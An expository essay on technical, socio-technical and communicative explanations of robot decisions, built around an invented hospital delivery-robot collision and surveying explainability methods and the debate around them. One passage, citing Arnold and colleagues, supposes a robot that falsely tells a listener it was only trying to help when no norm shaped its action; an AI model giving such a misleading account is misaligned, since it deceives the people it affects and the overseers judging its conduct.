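# Technical and socio-technical explanations of robot decisions

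## How a robot turns sensor readings into action, and what explaining that means

A robot's sensors measure its surroundings and its own body, software computes an action from those measurements, and motors carry the action out. In many recent robots, a learned model does some or all of the computing. When such a robot does something harmful or puzzling, the question "why did it do that?" has more than one kind of answer. A technical explanation accounts for the decision in terms of the model's inputs, internal computation and outputs. A socio-technical explanation also covers the operators, organisation, rules, training data and setting that led the deployed robot to act as it did. A communicative explanation is an account that someone chooses and words for a particular listener, often in dialogue with the robot.

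In an invented case, a hospital delivery robot carries medicines along a ward corridor at 0.8 metres per second. A patient with a walking frame comes out of a doorway. The robot does not stop, and it hits the frame. Its inputs are a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), wheel sensors that measure its speed, and the typed instruction "ward 4, urgent" from the pharmacy. The way engineers built the robot determines how it turns these inputs into wheel movements.

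### A modular robot

The older design is a chain of separate programs for perception, planning and control. Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, built the perception part for almost exactly this setting. A depth camera delivers 15 images a second, recording distance instead of colour to protect patients' privacy. Software removes the floor from each image, groups the remaining points into clusters and cuts out about 450 candidate regions. A neural network then sorts the regions into five classes: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing, people on crutches and people with walking frames. A Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with each new measurement, tracks each person's position and speed, even while somebody else blocks the view. A hidden Markov model smooths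 the class across successive images, so that one bad image does not cause a wheelchair user to be classified as a pedestrian.

The network alone classified 31.7% of people with walking frames as ordinary pedestrians. The complete system got the category right in all thirteen guidance runs, but the volunteers came from the lab, and thirteen runs are too few to tell us much about how the robot would perform on a ward. The detector is also nine years old, so we should not assume that current detectors have the same error rate. This type of error still matters because the robot set its speed according to the category it assigned to the person.

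Many robots combine data from several sensors at this stage, which engineers call sensor fusion. The delivery robot in *Look Further* (2026) locates people by merging several camera views with readings from a lidar that scans a single flat plane, since a three-dimensional lidar was too expensive. Fusion helps because sensors have different weaknesses. Lidar often misses low or transparent obstacles, according to *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026), while depth cameras produce noisy readings and can have their view blocked by objects.

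A global planner then usually computes a route across the building, and a local planner picks the speed and turn for the next moment to avoid obstacles. A controller converts that choice into wheel commands. These stages run at different rates. On the robot in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), pedestrian positions update 15 times a second, wall distances update 10 times a second, and speed commands go out 50 times a second, so about three consecutive commands use the same pedestrian reading. At one metre per second, the top speed of the care robot in *Lio* (2020), a robot moves about seven centimetres between such readings, which is harmless enough in itself. The pedestrian-study robot also has a second lidar that acts as an emergency collision detector. If a robot built this way hits somebody, there are two failures to explain, because the planner kept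 going and the backup did not stop it.

Each stage in a chain like this outputs values that a person can read. If the robot logs them, an engineer can look up whether the detector output "pedestrian" or "walking frame", the distance it reported, and the speed the planner then set.

### An end-to-end policy

The newer design replaces most of the chain with one learned function. Roboticists call a function that maps a robot's inputs to its actions a policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a language instruction, and often the robot's readings of its own state, and outputs actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

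π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …]

The observation oₜ is everything the model receives at time t: the camera images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ and the proprioception qₜ, which on a robot arm means joint angles and gripper position. The model outputs an action chunk Aₜ, a list of several future actions from a single query. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible chunk given the observation. Lidar is not a usual input, but engineers can add it, and the invented hospital robot has it.

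To build a VLA, engineers take a vision-language model already trained on web images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. An encoder turns the image and the words into arrays of numbers, a large network combines them, and an action head converts the result into motor commands. No part of this process has to correspond to the label "person with a walking frame". Another paper titled *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments on a UR5 industrial arm, describes modular systems as easier to interpret and control, but typically limited to predefined tasks and in need of extensive engineering for each new one. A VLA, by contrast, may carry skills across tasks, but its decision process is less transparent. Some of the models that Kadam and Parsa survey fall between the two designs. They first output a subtask in words, or a path drawn on the image,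 and a second policy acts on it.

It is not obvious in advance which inputs such a model relies on. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained matched policies with and without proprioception and tested them on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The robot succeeded in 54.6% of attempts without proprioception and 57.7% with the best of five methods of feeding it in. This gain was modest, and the uncertainty intervals for the other four methods included zero. They also cite earlier work in which proprioception harmed performance because the policy relied on it at the expense of vision. The policy carried out the movements for completing a task even though the camera showed that it had failed.

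Timing makes a particular movement harder to explain. Suppose the hospital robot ran a policy with chunks of 16 actions and executed 20 actions a second. One chunk would last 0.8 seconds, and the robot would travel 64 centimetres based on one observation. (Chunks are standard in manipulation, but Kadam and Parsa note that most navigation VLAs still predict a single step at a time.) To avoid pauses, some systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs, and the actions already under way cannot change. An engineer who examines the camera image from the moment of impact may therefore be looking at one that did not influence the wheels.

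Most VLAs also receive only current observations. The tracker of Vasquez and colleagues could keep tracking a patient who had passed behind another person, but a policy without memory has no information about a patient who was visible a second ago and is now behind the door.

In both designs, the output affects the next input. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes physical interaction as a closed loop, in which a robot's actions change the environment and the observations available for its next decision. Suppose the hospital robot swings left to avoid a trolley two seconds before it reaches the doorway. The swing points the camera at the wall, so the next images don't show the patient and the policy maintains the robot's speed. It is then unclear whether the decision to explain is the failure to brake or the swing. *MANGO* (2026), which covers automated testing of VLAs,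 treats behaviour as a trajectory built up chunk by chunk. An explanation has to specify which part of the trajectory it covers.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and only evidence from the relevant components can distinguish these causes. "The robot did not stop" likewise describes an outcome without identifying its cause.

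### What a why-question asks for

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) draws on a review by Miller of social science research on explanation, which holds that why-questions carry an implicit contrast. The asker wants to know why this happened instead of something else, which usually goes unspoken. "Why did it not stop?" can therefore call for different answers, depending on the contrast. If the asker means why the robot did not stop for this patient when it had stopped for a nurse a minute earlier, the answer lies in whatever differed between the two encounters, perhaps the frame or the patient's posture. If the asker means why it held its speed instead of slowing down at a doorway, as a porter would, the answer may be a speed setting. If the asker means why it was on the ward at all, and not in the service corridor, the answer is not in the model's computation.

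A single word can signal the contrast. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025), a study of robots in elder care, gives the example of a relative who asks why her father had meat today, then asks the same question with "again" at the end. Miller's review also found that people select a few causes out of many, that statistics rarely make effective explanations, and that explaining is a social act that depends on what the listener needs to understand. An accurate table of how much each sensor contributed to the collision could therefore still be useless to the patient.

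Two people may both ask why a robot did one thing rather than another and still want different kinds of answer. Arnold and colleagues distinguish causal explanation (how the system came to act), purposive explanation (what goal or task the action served) and justificatory explanation (which norms bore on the action, and why the robot kept or broke them). They say a causal explanation needs more than correlation, and illustrate this with an old example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can compute a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. They compare the robot's architecture to the flagpole and its behaviour to the shadow, so a pattern that lets an observer predict the robot's behaviour does not by itself explain it.

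A robot's action can have a causal and a purposive explanation but no justificatory one. In an incident they recount from Pittsburgh, a delivery robot from the company Starship stopped at a street corner and blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get off the road. The causal explanation is that the robot was designed to wait at that spot until the crossing light changed. The purposive explanation is that it was there to cross the street. No justificatory explanation was available, because the robot had no representation of a norm against blocking people. The designers promised to change the robot's map.

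Arnold and colleagues argue that an explanation citing norms must still describe accurately why the robot acted. In their view, a robot that says it was only trying to help is manipulating the listener if no norm played a part inside the system. This standard is hard for an end-to-end policy to meet, because such a policy may usually drive considerately without containing any rule an engineer could identify.

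### Answers to the hospital case

A technical explanation of the hospital collision might be that the camera image showed an upright person, the thin legs of the walking frame returned few lidar points, and the model computed a command to hold 0.8 metres per second from those inputs. A socio-technical explanation might be that managers had moved the robot from the service corridor to a rehabilitation ward and raised its speed limit, the training recordings contained few walking frames, and nobody had tested the robot with one. A communicative explanation, for the patient, might be: "The robot did not detect your walking frame, so it did not slow down. It has shut down now, and a nurse will stay with you." All three could be true at once, but the explanation for the patient depends on the technical finding and would be false if the lidar had registered the frame clearly.

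The term "socio-technical" comes from coal mining. In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were studying productivity in Britain's newly nationalised pits, where output had not kept pace with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner on the Institute's staff, returned from a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported a different way of working in the Haighmoor seam. Under the prevailing longwall method, managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. In the Haighmoor, small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Absenteeism and accidents were low and productivity was high.

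Trist and Bamforth published the first study in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). Trist proposed that a workplace is a socio-technical system, whose results depend on the fit between the people and the equipment, and he called hospitals "inherently socio-technical". The evidence was suggestive rather than conclusive. Better roof control had also changed how miners could work the Haighmoor, so comparing it with the rest of the pit did not isolate the effect of how the work was organised, and the 1981 account is a founder's recollection. Trist was interested in productivity and job satisfaction, and had no theory of why a machine makes a particular choice. But his idea that the same equipment can produce very different results under different arrangements also applies to robots.

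### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether anyone can identify the inputs that drove a decision. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning techniques, states that the competence of an end-to-end VLA "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". The survey contrasts VLAs with robots that write their own code, which is a reason to emphasize the difference between them. Its claim seems too strong, because an auditor can change a policy's inputs and observe what the robot does without reading the policy's weights. It is harder to determine how much such tests can establish, particularly when the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

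Suppose the audit shows that the robot's decision depended on the sparse lidar returns. Is that enough to explain the collision and prevent the next one? An advocate of technical explanation can say that it gives the engineers something definite to fix, and that changing the robot's route doesn't make up for a model nobody understands. An advocate of socio-technical explanation can reply that the engineers may fix the lidar and the hospital may then send the robot, at the same raised speed, among patients on crutches. The answer depends largely on whether the next accident would involve the same input as the last one or only the same working arrangements.

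Another question is what explanation each affected person is owed. The same event affected the patient, the nurse who has to work beside the robot tomorrow, the technician and the hospital's safety officer, and each would use an explanation differently. Arnold and colleagues observe that a person in a hospital room cannot wait for a thorough audit of the system, but deserves better than a slogan with no connection to how the robot works. It remains open whether a short, truthful sentence is all the patient is owed, or whether she may also ask for the record behind it.

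## The view that an explanation must describe the computation

One school of thought holds that the explanation in the hospital case is the record behind the short sentence the patient heard. The robot kept moving because a program computed a command from certain inputs, so explaining the movement means identifying those inputs and what the program did with them. Managers and ward routes may also have mattered, but on this view they could affect the wheels only through the computation. An account that omits the computation therefore omits the cause nearest to the injury.

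The main argument for this view is that other people can check an explanation that describes the computation. Suppose an engineer claims that the robot held its speed because the walking frame returned few lidar points. Others can replay the recorded inputs, add the points that a solid object would have returned, and see whether the policy brakes. If it doesn't, her explanation is wrong. An explanation that cites incautious management in the month before the accident can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun that month with more cautious managers.

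Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, set out the logic of such tests with a three-step "ladder of causation" that they take from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie:

- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y when we observe x.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y when somebody sets x and then observes z.
- A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

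Ordinary operating logs support only the first step, finding associations. They might show that the robot brakes late near walking frames, but if patients use frames mostly in the crowded morning hours, the crowding may be the cause. Changing only the lidar returns is an intervention. Making that change to the recording of this collision addresses a counterfactual question, such as "Why did it do this and not that?"

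Engineers can also use an account of the computation to work out what to repair. Such an account does not rest on anyone's testimony, because the policy will compute the same probabilities from the same inputs, whoever runs it. An account of who approved the speed limit, or of how colleagues had used the robot (which advocates of social transparency would add to explanations), depends on memory and candour, and after an injury the hospital and the manufacturer each have reasons to describe events in their own favour.

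### Publishing, designing for reading, and explaining afterwards

People who share this view disagree about what it requires. The least demanding answer is to publish the code and weights. Whether that helps depends on why the model was opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models too complicated for anyone to understand from models that are merely proprietary. COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its developer released it.

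Even when a vision-language-action model (VLA) is open source, as OpenVLA is, nobody can read through its weights and see why an arm reached for the wrong cup. Publishing the weights is still useful, because some tests need access to a network's inner layers.

The more demanding approach is to build the robot so that every step of a decision has a meaning. Engineers can instead keep an opaque policy and construct an explanation after the robot has acted.

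### A navigator that reports its votes

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) uses a robot with a readable navigation controller, SemaFORR, which picks one move or turn at a time. SemaFORR applies fixed rules first. One sends the robot toward the target if it is in view and unobstructed, and another blocks any move that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. When the rules leave several actions open, procedures called Advisors, each with a single aim, score each action from 0 to 10. The controller then picks the action with the highest total.

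Korpan and colleagues work through a case with four Advisors, in which action 4 is to move forward 1.6 metres:

| Advisor's aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Use areas that many past routes crossed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

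To turn the scores into a sentence, WHY calculates how far each Advisor favoured the winning action over the alternatives:

tᵢₖ = (cᵢₖ − c̄ᵢ) / σᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is Advisor i's score for action k, and c̄ᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that Advisor's scores. The target Advisor gets 1.49, which WHY translates as "want". The Advisor for unfamiliar places gets −0.78, which it translates as "don't want". WHY drops scores between −0.75 and 0.75 as minor influences. The robot therefore reports that it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has been.

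That sentence is true, but it omits the obstacle Advisor, whose 0.71 falls just short of the cut-off. Without that Advisor's scores, actions 3 and 4 would tie at 12 and the controller would choose between them at random, so the outcome could have been different. Anyone with the table can see this in a minute, which is a good argument for readable designs.

WHY also reports how confident the robot is, partly from a measure of agreement among the n Advisors:

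Gₖ = 2 · (Cₖ / 10n) · (1 − Cₖ / 10n)

Cₖ is the action's total score. For action 4 the formula gives about 0.50, the maximum, and the robot correctly reports that its reasons conflict. But the formula uses only the total, so the robot would report the same conflict if four Advisors agreed perfectly and each gave 5.5. Even when the underlying decision is readable, someone has to check the step that puts it into words.

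Korpan and colleagues ran the system in simulation on a 60-by-90-metre office floor. The robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions, and each explanation took under 3 milliseconds on average. The Advisors made 84,920 of the decisions, and by the measure above they conflicted in 67% of those. The explanations scored at about an American sixth-grade level on a readability formula. The team chose the numerical cut-offs by inspecting thousands of decisions. They had not yet tested the explanations on people, so the simulation shows that the explanations are fast and varied, but not whether they would help a companion understand the robot better.

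### Searching for the change that would have mattered

Removing an Advisor's votes to see what happens is a small counterfactual test. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) automates this kind of test for behaviour trees, a common way of programming robots. The program sends a signal down a tree of instructions at regular intervals. A "sequence" node runs its branches from left to right and succeeds only if they all succeed, while a "fallback" node tries them in turn until one succeeds. The leaves check conditions or carry out actions.

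The method logs past states and builds a causal graph from the tree and the engineers' knowledge. The engineers specify what each leaf reads and alters, and how the variables in the robot's surroundings affect one another. When someone asks why the robot did A and not B, the software restores the values from that moment. It then sets one earlier variable to a different value, overriding that variable's own causes, and recalculates everything downstream. If B results, the variable's actual value counts as a reason for A. If no single change produces B, the software tries changing pairs of variables, then larger sets.

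In one example, a robot leads a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence of symbols. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated it. The caregiver can then ask why the level was 0.8. (On a real robot that number would be an estimate. If the estimate were wrong, the answer would still describe the computation correctly.)

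To check the method, Love and colleagues altered one starting variable at a time in randomly generated trees and compared the robot's behaviour before and after. The behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and in all 687 the software listed the altered variable among the reasons. In the simulated memory exercise, 196 of 200 alterations changed the behaviour, and the software again listed the altered variable every time. These perfect scores are less impressive because the test required only that the right explanation be somewhere in the list, and in the memory exercise the software returned an average of nearly ten explanations per question, and sometimes as many as 37. The causal graph also matched the simulation by design. Love and colleagues acknowledge that if engineers forget to record that a leaf alters some variable, the search will miss every explanation that depends on that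 link.

### Testing a concept inside a neural network

A neural network has no labelled votes or branches. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) presents BaTCAVe, a method that lets the auditor supply the labels. The auditor names a concept, such as "dark" or "orange", and BaTCAVe tests whether it influenced a decision.

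The auditor collects inputs that show the concept and others that do not, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The software looks for a direction in that layer's activations that separates the two sets. Many directions may separate them about equally well, so it estimates a probability distribution over directions and draws R samples. For each of N test inputs, it then calculates whether a small push along each sampled direction would strengthen the action in question. The score is the share of cases in which it would:

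s̄ = (1 / RN) Σₙ Σᵣ 1[gₙ · vᵣ > 0]

In this formula gₙ is the gradient of the action with respect to the layer's activations on input n, vᵣ is a sampled direction, and 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Sagar and colleagues advise trusting a score only when the directions separate the two sets well and the scores vary little from sample to sample. If the separation is poor, the auditor should discard the result. If it is good but the scores vary widely, several explanations remain possible.

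They tried the method on a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained an image network on 175 pictures of obstacles and 175 of free space, using an orange box as the obstacle, until it classified every validation image correctly. Twenty engineering students, each with at least a year's experience of training neural networks, read a description of the network and looked at the training images. Many guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. BaTCAVe indicated that the network had learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones, and the box was fairly dark. The team confirmed this by gradually changing the box's brightness and watching the network's confidence change. Input attribution methods, which mark the pixels that mattered, highlighted the box but didn't show whether its colour or its darkness mattered.

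This experiment is good evidence for the technical view. The students had the relevant facts and experience, but any of them who honestly explained what the robot had learned would probably have been wrong. The finding also led the team to correct the network by retraining only its last layer, which made orange more prominent relative to darkness, as they had intended.

In a second experiment, on a simulated self-driving car, a concept scored zero in the last image-processing layer and 0.822 in a later one. Sagar and colleagues concluded that the driving policy needed more training and the image encoder did not. This diagnosis is plausible, but retraining would have to confirm it.

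The method has limits that matter for VLAs. It tests only the concepts somebody thinks of, so a team that never considered darkness would not have found the JetBot's shortcut. The score measures how often a push helps, but not how much. Results also varied with the type of input. When a simulated arm lifted a cube using exact positions, the cube's position scored 0.98 ± 0.10 for upward movements. When the team instead gave the arm a camera, which most VLAs depend on, the scores for visual concepts became highly uncertain.

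### Sending the question to the right module

Many robots mix readable and opaque parts, and the person asking usually doesn't know which part is responsible. In *HEXAR* (January 2026), Love, Gebellí and colleagues address this with a separate explainer for each module and a selector that chooses among them. They built the system on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot assigned household tasks. A large language model explains the task planner, and another explains navigation from its logs. A causal model covers the skill of asking people for help, a fixed template covers speech, and an attribution method covers a classifier that recommends pizzas. If a module has failed or the plan is invalid, the selector uses the corresponding explainer. Otherwise a language model picks one based on the question.

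The team staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who refuses to help. Each situation had three task instructions, and each question had three wordings, which gave 180 variations. They compared HEXAR with a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers, and with a single language model that read all the logs.

| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause with no false statement | Average time |
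|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One language model, all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged version shows why selection matters. In one trial the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, while the merged version also falsely claimed that the plan had been faulty. The selector chose correctly 179 times out of 180. Its one mistake came when the planner had left out a trip to the living room and the selector passed the question to the navigation explainer, which had no record of a problem.

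Three of the paper's co-authors judged the answers without knowing which system produced each one, and they rarely disagreed. All the results come from one robot in one flat. The language model was Phi-4, which can run on a consumer graphics card, and a larger model might read a full set of logs more accurately. The single-model baseline was competitive on navigation and planning, and did badly mainly on the help-seeking skill, where HEXAR had its causal model. HEXAR also needs several modules to choose between, and a VLA that turns images directly into movements may have only one.

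### Explain the black box or replace it

Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She mainly criticises simple models trained to imitate complicated ones. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misleads in a tenth of cases, and even when the two agree, they may use different information. The news organisation ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS that relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

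This argument is weaker against BaTCAVe than against imitations, because BaTCAVe measures the network itself, and the brightness test changed what the real network received. Her complaint that explanations leave too much out still applies. She shows that a map of the pixels a network used can look almost identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Similarly, a high score for darkness does not show how the network uses darkness.

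Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. Three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS did with more than 130 factors. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the readable results helped the team find errors in the data. She therefore suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and notes that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

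Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data in which each column already has a meaning, whereas a robot's camera delivers pixels. For computer vision, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Sagar and colleagues argue, against Rudin, that engineers cannot simply discard neural networks that perform so well. In robot manipulation, the success of VLAs strengthens their case, because neither Rudin's examples nor the readable systems above include a policy that can follow a spoken request to tidy an unfamiliar table.

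Still, this success is compatible with Rudin's milder rule, which always allowed a black box where nothing readable performs as well. Under that rule, a hospital that only wants medicines carried along a corridor would have to justify choosing a VLA, because it can buy a modular robot. A VLA would be much easier to justify for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects. The stricter rule could block a VLA in both cases, because it is nearly impossible to prove that no readable alternative exists.

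In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues propose using machine learning for a robot's motor control and raw perception, and a knowledge-based program to interpret what the robot perceives and make its decisions. In their simulation, a drone and a ground vehicle look for a man's lost keys. On-screen panels show the vehicle's goals and reasoning, including the unmet conditions that lead it to ask what the keys look like and where he last saw them. The panels don't show what controls the robots' movements, and the paper calls it pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm.

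That seems reasonable for a search for keys, but much less so for a collision. The hospital robot's failure to brake could have come from its perception or motor control, which this design leaves opaque. The demonstration also doesn't compare the robots' performance with a learned policy's. Kadam and Parsa describe VLAs that first output a subtask in words. These have nearly the same division, but start from a learned policy. The words make the robot easier to follow, but an auditor would still have to change them and see whether the movement changes too.

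### Who is supposed to read it

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues object in *Uncommon ground* that explanations of a model's internal mechanisms are often unsuitable for non-experts. The patient would learn nothing from a gradient, and probably little from a list of ten counterfactuals.

Defenders of the technical view can accept this, because they have other readers in mind. Sagar and colleagues write for engineers who debug robots and for the legislative bodies that would certify them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. The patient could benefit from an audit they never read if it leads someone to fix the robot, just as passengers benefit from aircraft inspection reports.

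Not everyone who holds this view accepts that division of labour. Nirenburg and colleagues put end users first and treat help for developers as a separate concern, and Korpan and colleagues designed WHY for the person walking beside the robot. Leaving the details to experts also disadvantages the patient. She cannot run the tests herself, so she has to take an engineer's word for the results, and that engineer may work for the company that built the robot.

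## The view that an explanation must describe the deployed system

Suppose the engineer is right that the hospital robot held its speed because the walking frame returned few lidar points. Suppose also that the robot had spent the previous year in the service corridor, running the same policy and carrying the same medicines, without hitting anybody. The policy can't by itself explain why the robot was safe that year and later had a collision. Advocates of socio-technical explanation base their case on this point.

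Some invented numbers make the point more exact. Let h(π, s) be the probability that a robot with policy π fails to brake in situation s, and let P(s | E) be the share of encounters in setting E that are of that kind. The robot's failure rate in that setting is

R(π, E) = Σₛ P(s | E) · h(π, s)

Suppose a robot fails to brake for one in 100 people who use walking frames and one in 10,000 people who don't. In the service corridor, 10 of every 10,000 people it meets use a frame, so it fails about once in 10,000 encounters. On the rehabilitation ward, 4,000 of every 10,000 use one, so it fails about 41 times. Moving the robot from the corridor to the ward makes it about 37 times as likely to fail, even though its policy is unchanged.

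If managers raised the robot's speed limit from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, a robot moving at the limit would hit a person with about 2.6 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Many robots enforce such a limit in a controller outside the learned policy, so an engineer who studied only the policy would miss it.

A defender of the technical view can fairly reply that h is a fact about the policy, and that a policy which braked for walking frames would have been safer in both places. So the policy is relevant but not enough, and the right answer depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. The policy can't explain why the robot hit someone here and not in the corridor, since it was the same in both. But it may be most of the answer to why this robot hit someone when another maker's robot would have stopped. A hospital's safety officer will usually care more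 about the first question, because she can move a robot but can't retrain it.

### Abstraction errors

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit causes mistakes when the property that matters belongs to something larger than the software. They write about fairness in machine learning, and argue that courts and employers can be fair or unfair but a scoring tool cannot be either apart from its use. They call treating fairness as a property of the tool alone an abstraction error, and describe five forms of it, which they call traps.

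The framing trap is leaving part of the relevant system out of the model. For example, a tool that scores defendants on the risk that they will miss a court date might come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level at given thresholds. If the judge who sees the scores follows only some of them, or departs from them more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee can fail even though the tool computes exactly what its designers intended. A robot maker would fall into the same trap by promising that the robot will stop in time while assuming that ward staff keep trolleys out of the doorways.

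The portability trap is closest to the hospital case. It occurs when designers reuse a tool built for one social setting in another, where it misleads or does harm. Selbst and colleagues say this can happen even between two courts. They add that the usual technical remedies for moving a model to new data are too limited, because they treat a change of context as only a shift in the data's statistics. By that standard, the formula above is also too limited. It treats a ward as a corridor with a different mix of people, and omits that a therapist may have told the patient not to stop walking for anything.

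The other three traps are reducing a social concept to a mathematical definition (formalism), overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it (the ripple effect), and failing to consider that the best solution may involve no technology (solutionism). As an example of the ripple effect, nurses on the ward might get used to clearing a path for the robot, which would make it look safer than it is until a night when fewer nurses are there to clear the way.

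The formalism trap matters less for safety than for fairness, because people disagree less about whether a robot struck a walking frame than about what fairness means. The framing and portability traps don't depend on that disagreement. They still apply to safety because a collision rate, like a rate of unfair detention, results from the whole deployed system.

### What "context" includes

The word "context" can be vague, and roboticists rarely define it. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, searched 27,843 articles from five robotics venues and found 58 that made substantial use of the term "social context". Only four of them defined it. One defined it as the positions and velocities of the other agents, and another by the angle at which two agents approach each other. The other two included roles, status and cultural norms.

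Thompson and colleagues draw three components from these definitions: the environment, the individual agents, and the associations between agents. They propose a model of the social context of a single interaction. They define an interaction as a series of actions, with a beginning and an end, by at least one human and at least one robot. The human and the robot need not be communicating. A robot that drives past people who only adjust their steps is also interacting with them, so the patient in the doorway is interacting with the robot.

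For the hospital collision, the environment includes the narrow corridor and the ward's custom that patients have right of way. The agents are the patient, with her walking speed and her frame, the robot, and perhaps a nurse. The associations include how the patient and the robot were facing and whether the nurse had any authority over the robot. Some of this, such as positions and velocities, is already in the robot's inputs. A technical explanation can deal with those, so an advocate of the socio-technical view gains little by pointing to them. But no sensor on this robot measures the nurse's authority or the ward's custom.

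The model is a good guide to what investigators should record about the encounter. It is less suited to earlier events because an interaction has a start and an end, and the manager raised the speed limit weeks before this one started.

### Who did what, when and why

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), propose a way to record some of that history. They begin with a story about a salesperson at a cloud software company. A pricing tool recommends a price for a large client. She studies the tool's explanations, finds them convincing and makes the bid, but the client chooses a competitor. They say the reason may be the client's budget, a regulation or a pandemic, which no description of the model would have revealed but her colleagues might have known about.

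Their remedy is social transparency, which means attaching to an AI system's output a record of who did what with earlier outputs, when, and why. Their mock-up of a sales screen shows the recommended price at the top, with a conventional explanation listing the factors that counted most. Below that is a summary of how many colleagues received a recommendation and how many sold at the recommended price, followed by the records of three of them. In Ehsan and Riedl's (2024) retelling of the example in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, the salesperson could have seen that more than 65% of his peers had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

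Ehsan and colleagues used the mock-up in interviews with 29 people who use or build AI systems in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. They concluded that such records make context visible at the level of the AI, the particular decision and the organisation. Seeing the records could help people judge how far to trust the AI and make better decisions, and could help organisations act collectively. Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that social transparency "helped" people do these things. The earlier, more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the participants were reacting to an imagined tool and such interviews can't show whether anybody would have priced a bid more successfully.

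The question also changes partway through the sales story. The tool explained why it recommended that price, and its explanations may have been entirely correct. Afterwards, the salesperson wants to know why the client said no. A defender of the technical view could therefore say that the model's explanation didn't fail, because nobody had asked it about the client. Ehsan and colleagues would answer that the salesperson cared about the recommendation only as a means to a sale. That seems right about salespeople, and about patients, who want to know why they were hurt. It is less obviously right about the engineer, who has to repair the model whatever the client thought.

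This work concerns decision-support software, in which a program advises and a person decides. Neither paper tests social transparency on a robot, where conditions are very different. A robot sends commands to its wheels many times a second without anyone accepting or rejecting them, so there is no human decision to annotate for each command. The salesperson can use the records when setting a price, but the robot's policy doesn't take a log of nurses' complaints as input. A patient who meets the robot in a doorway also has no time to consult a screen.

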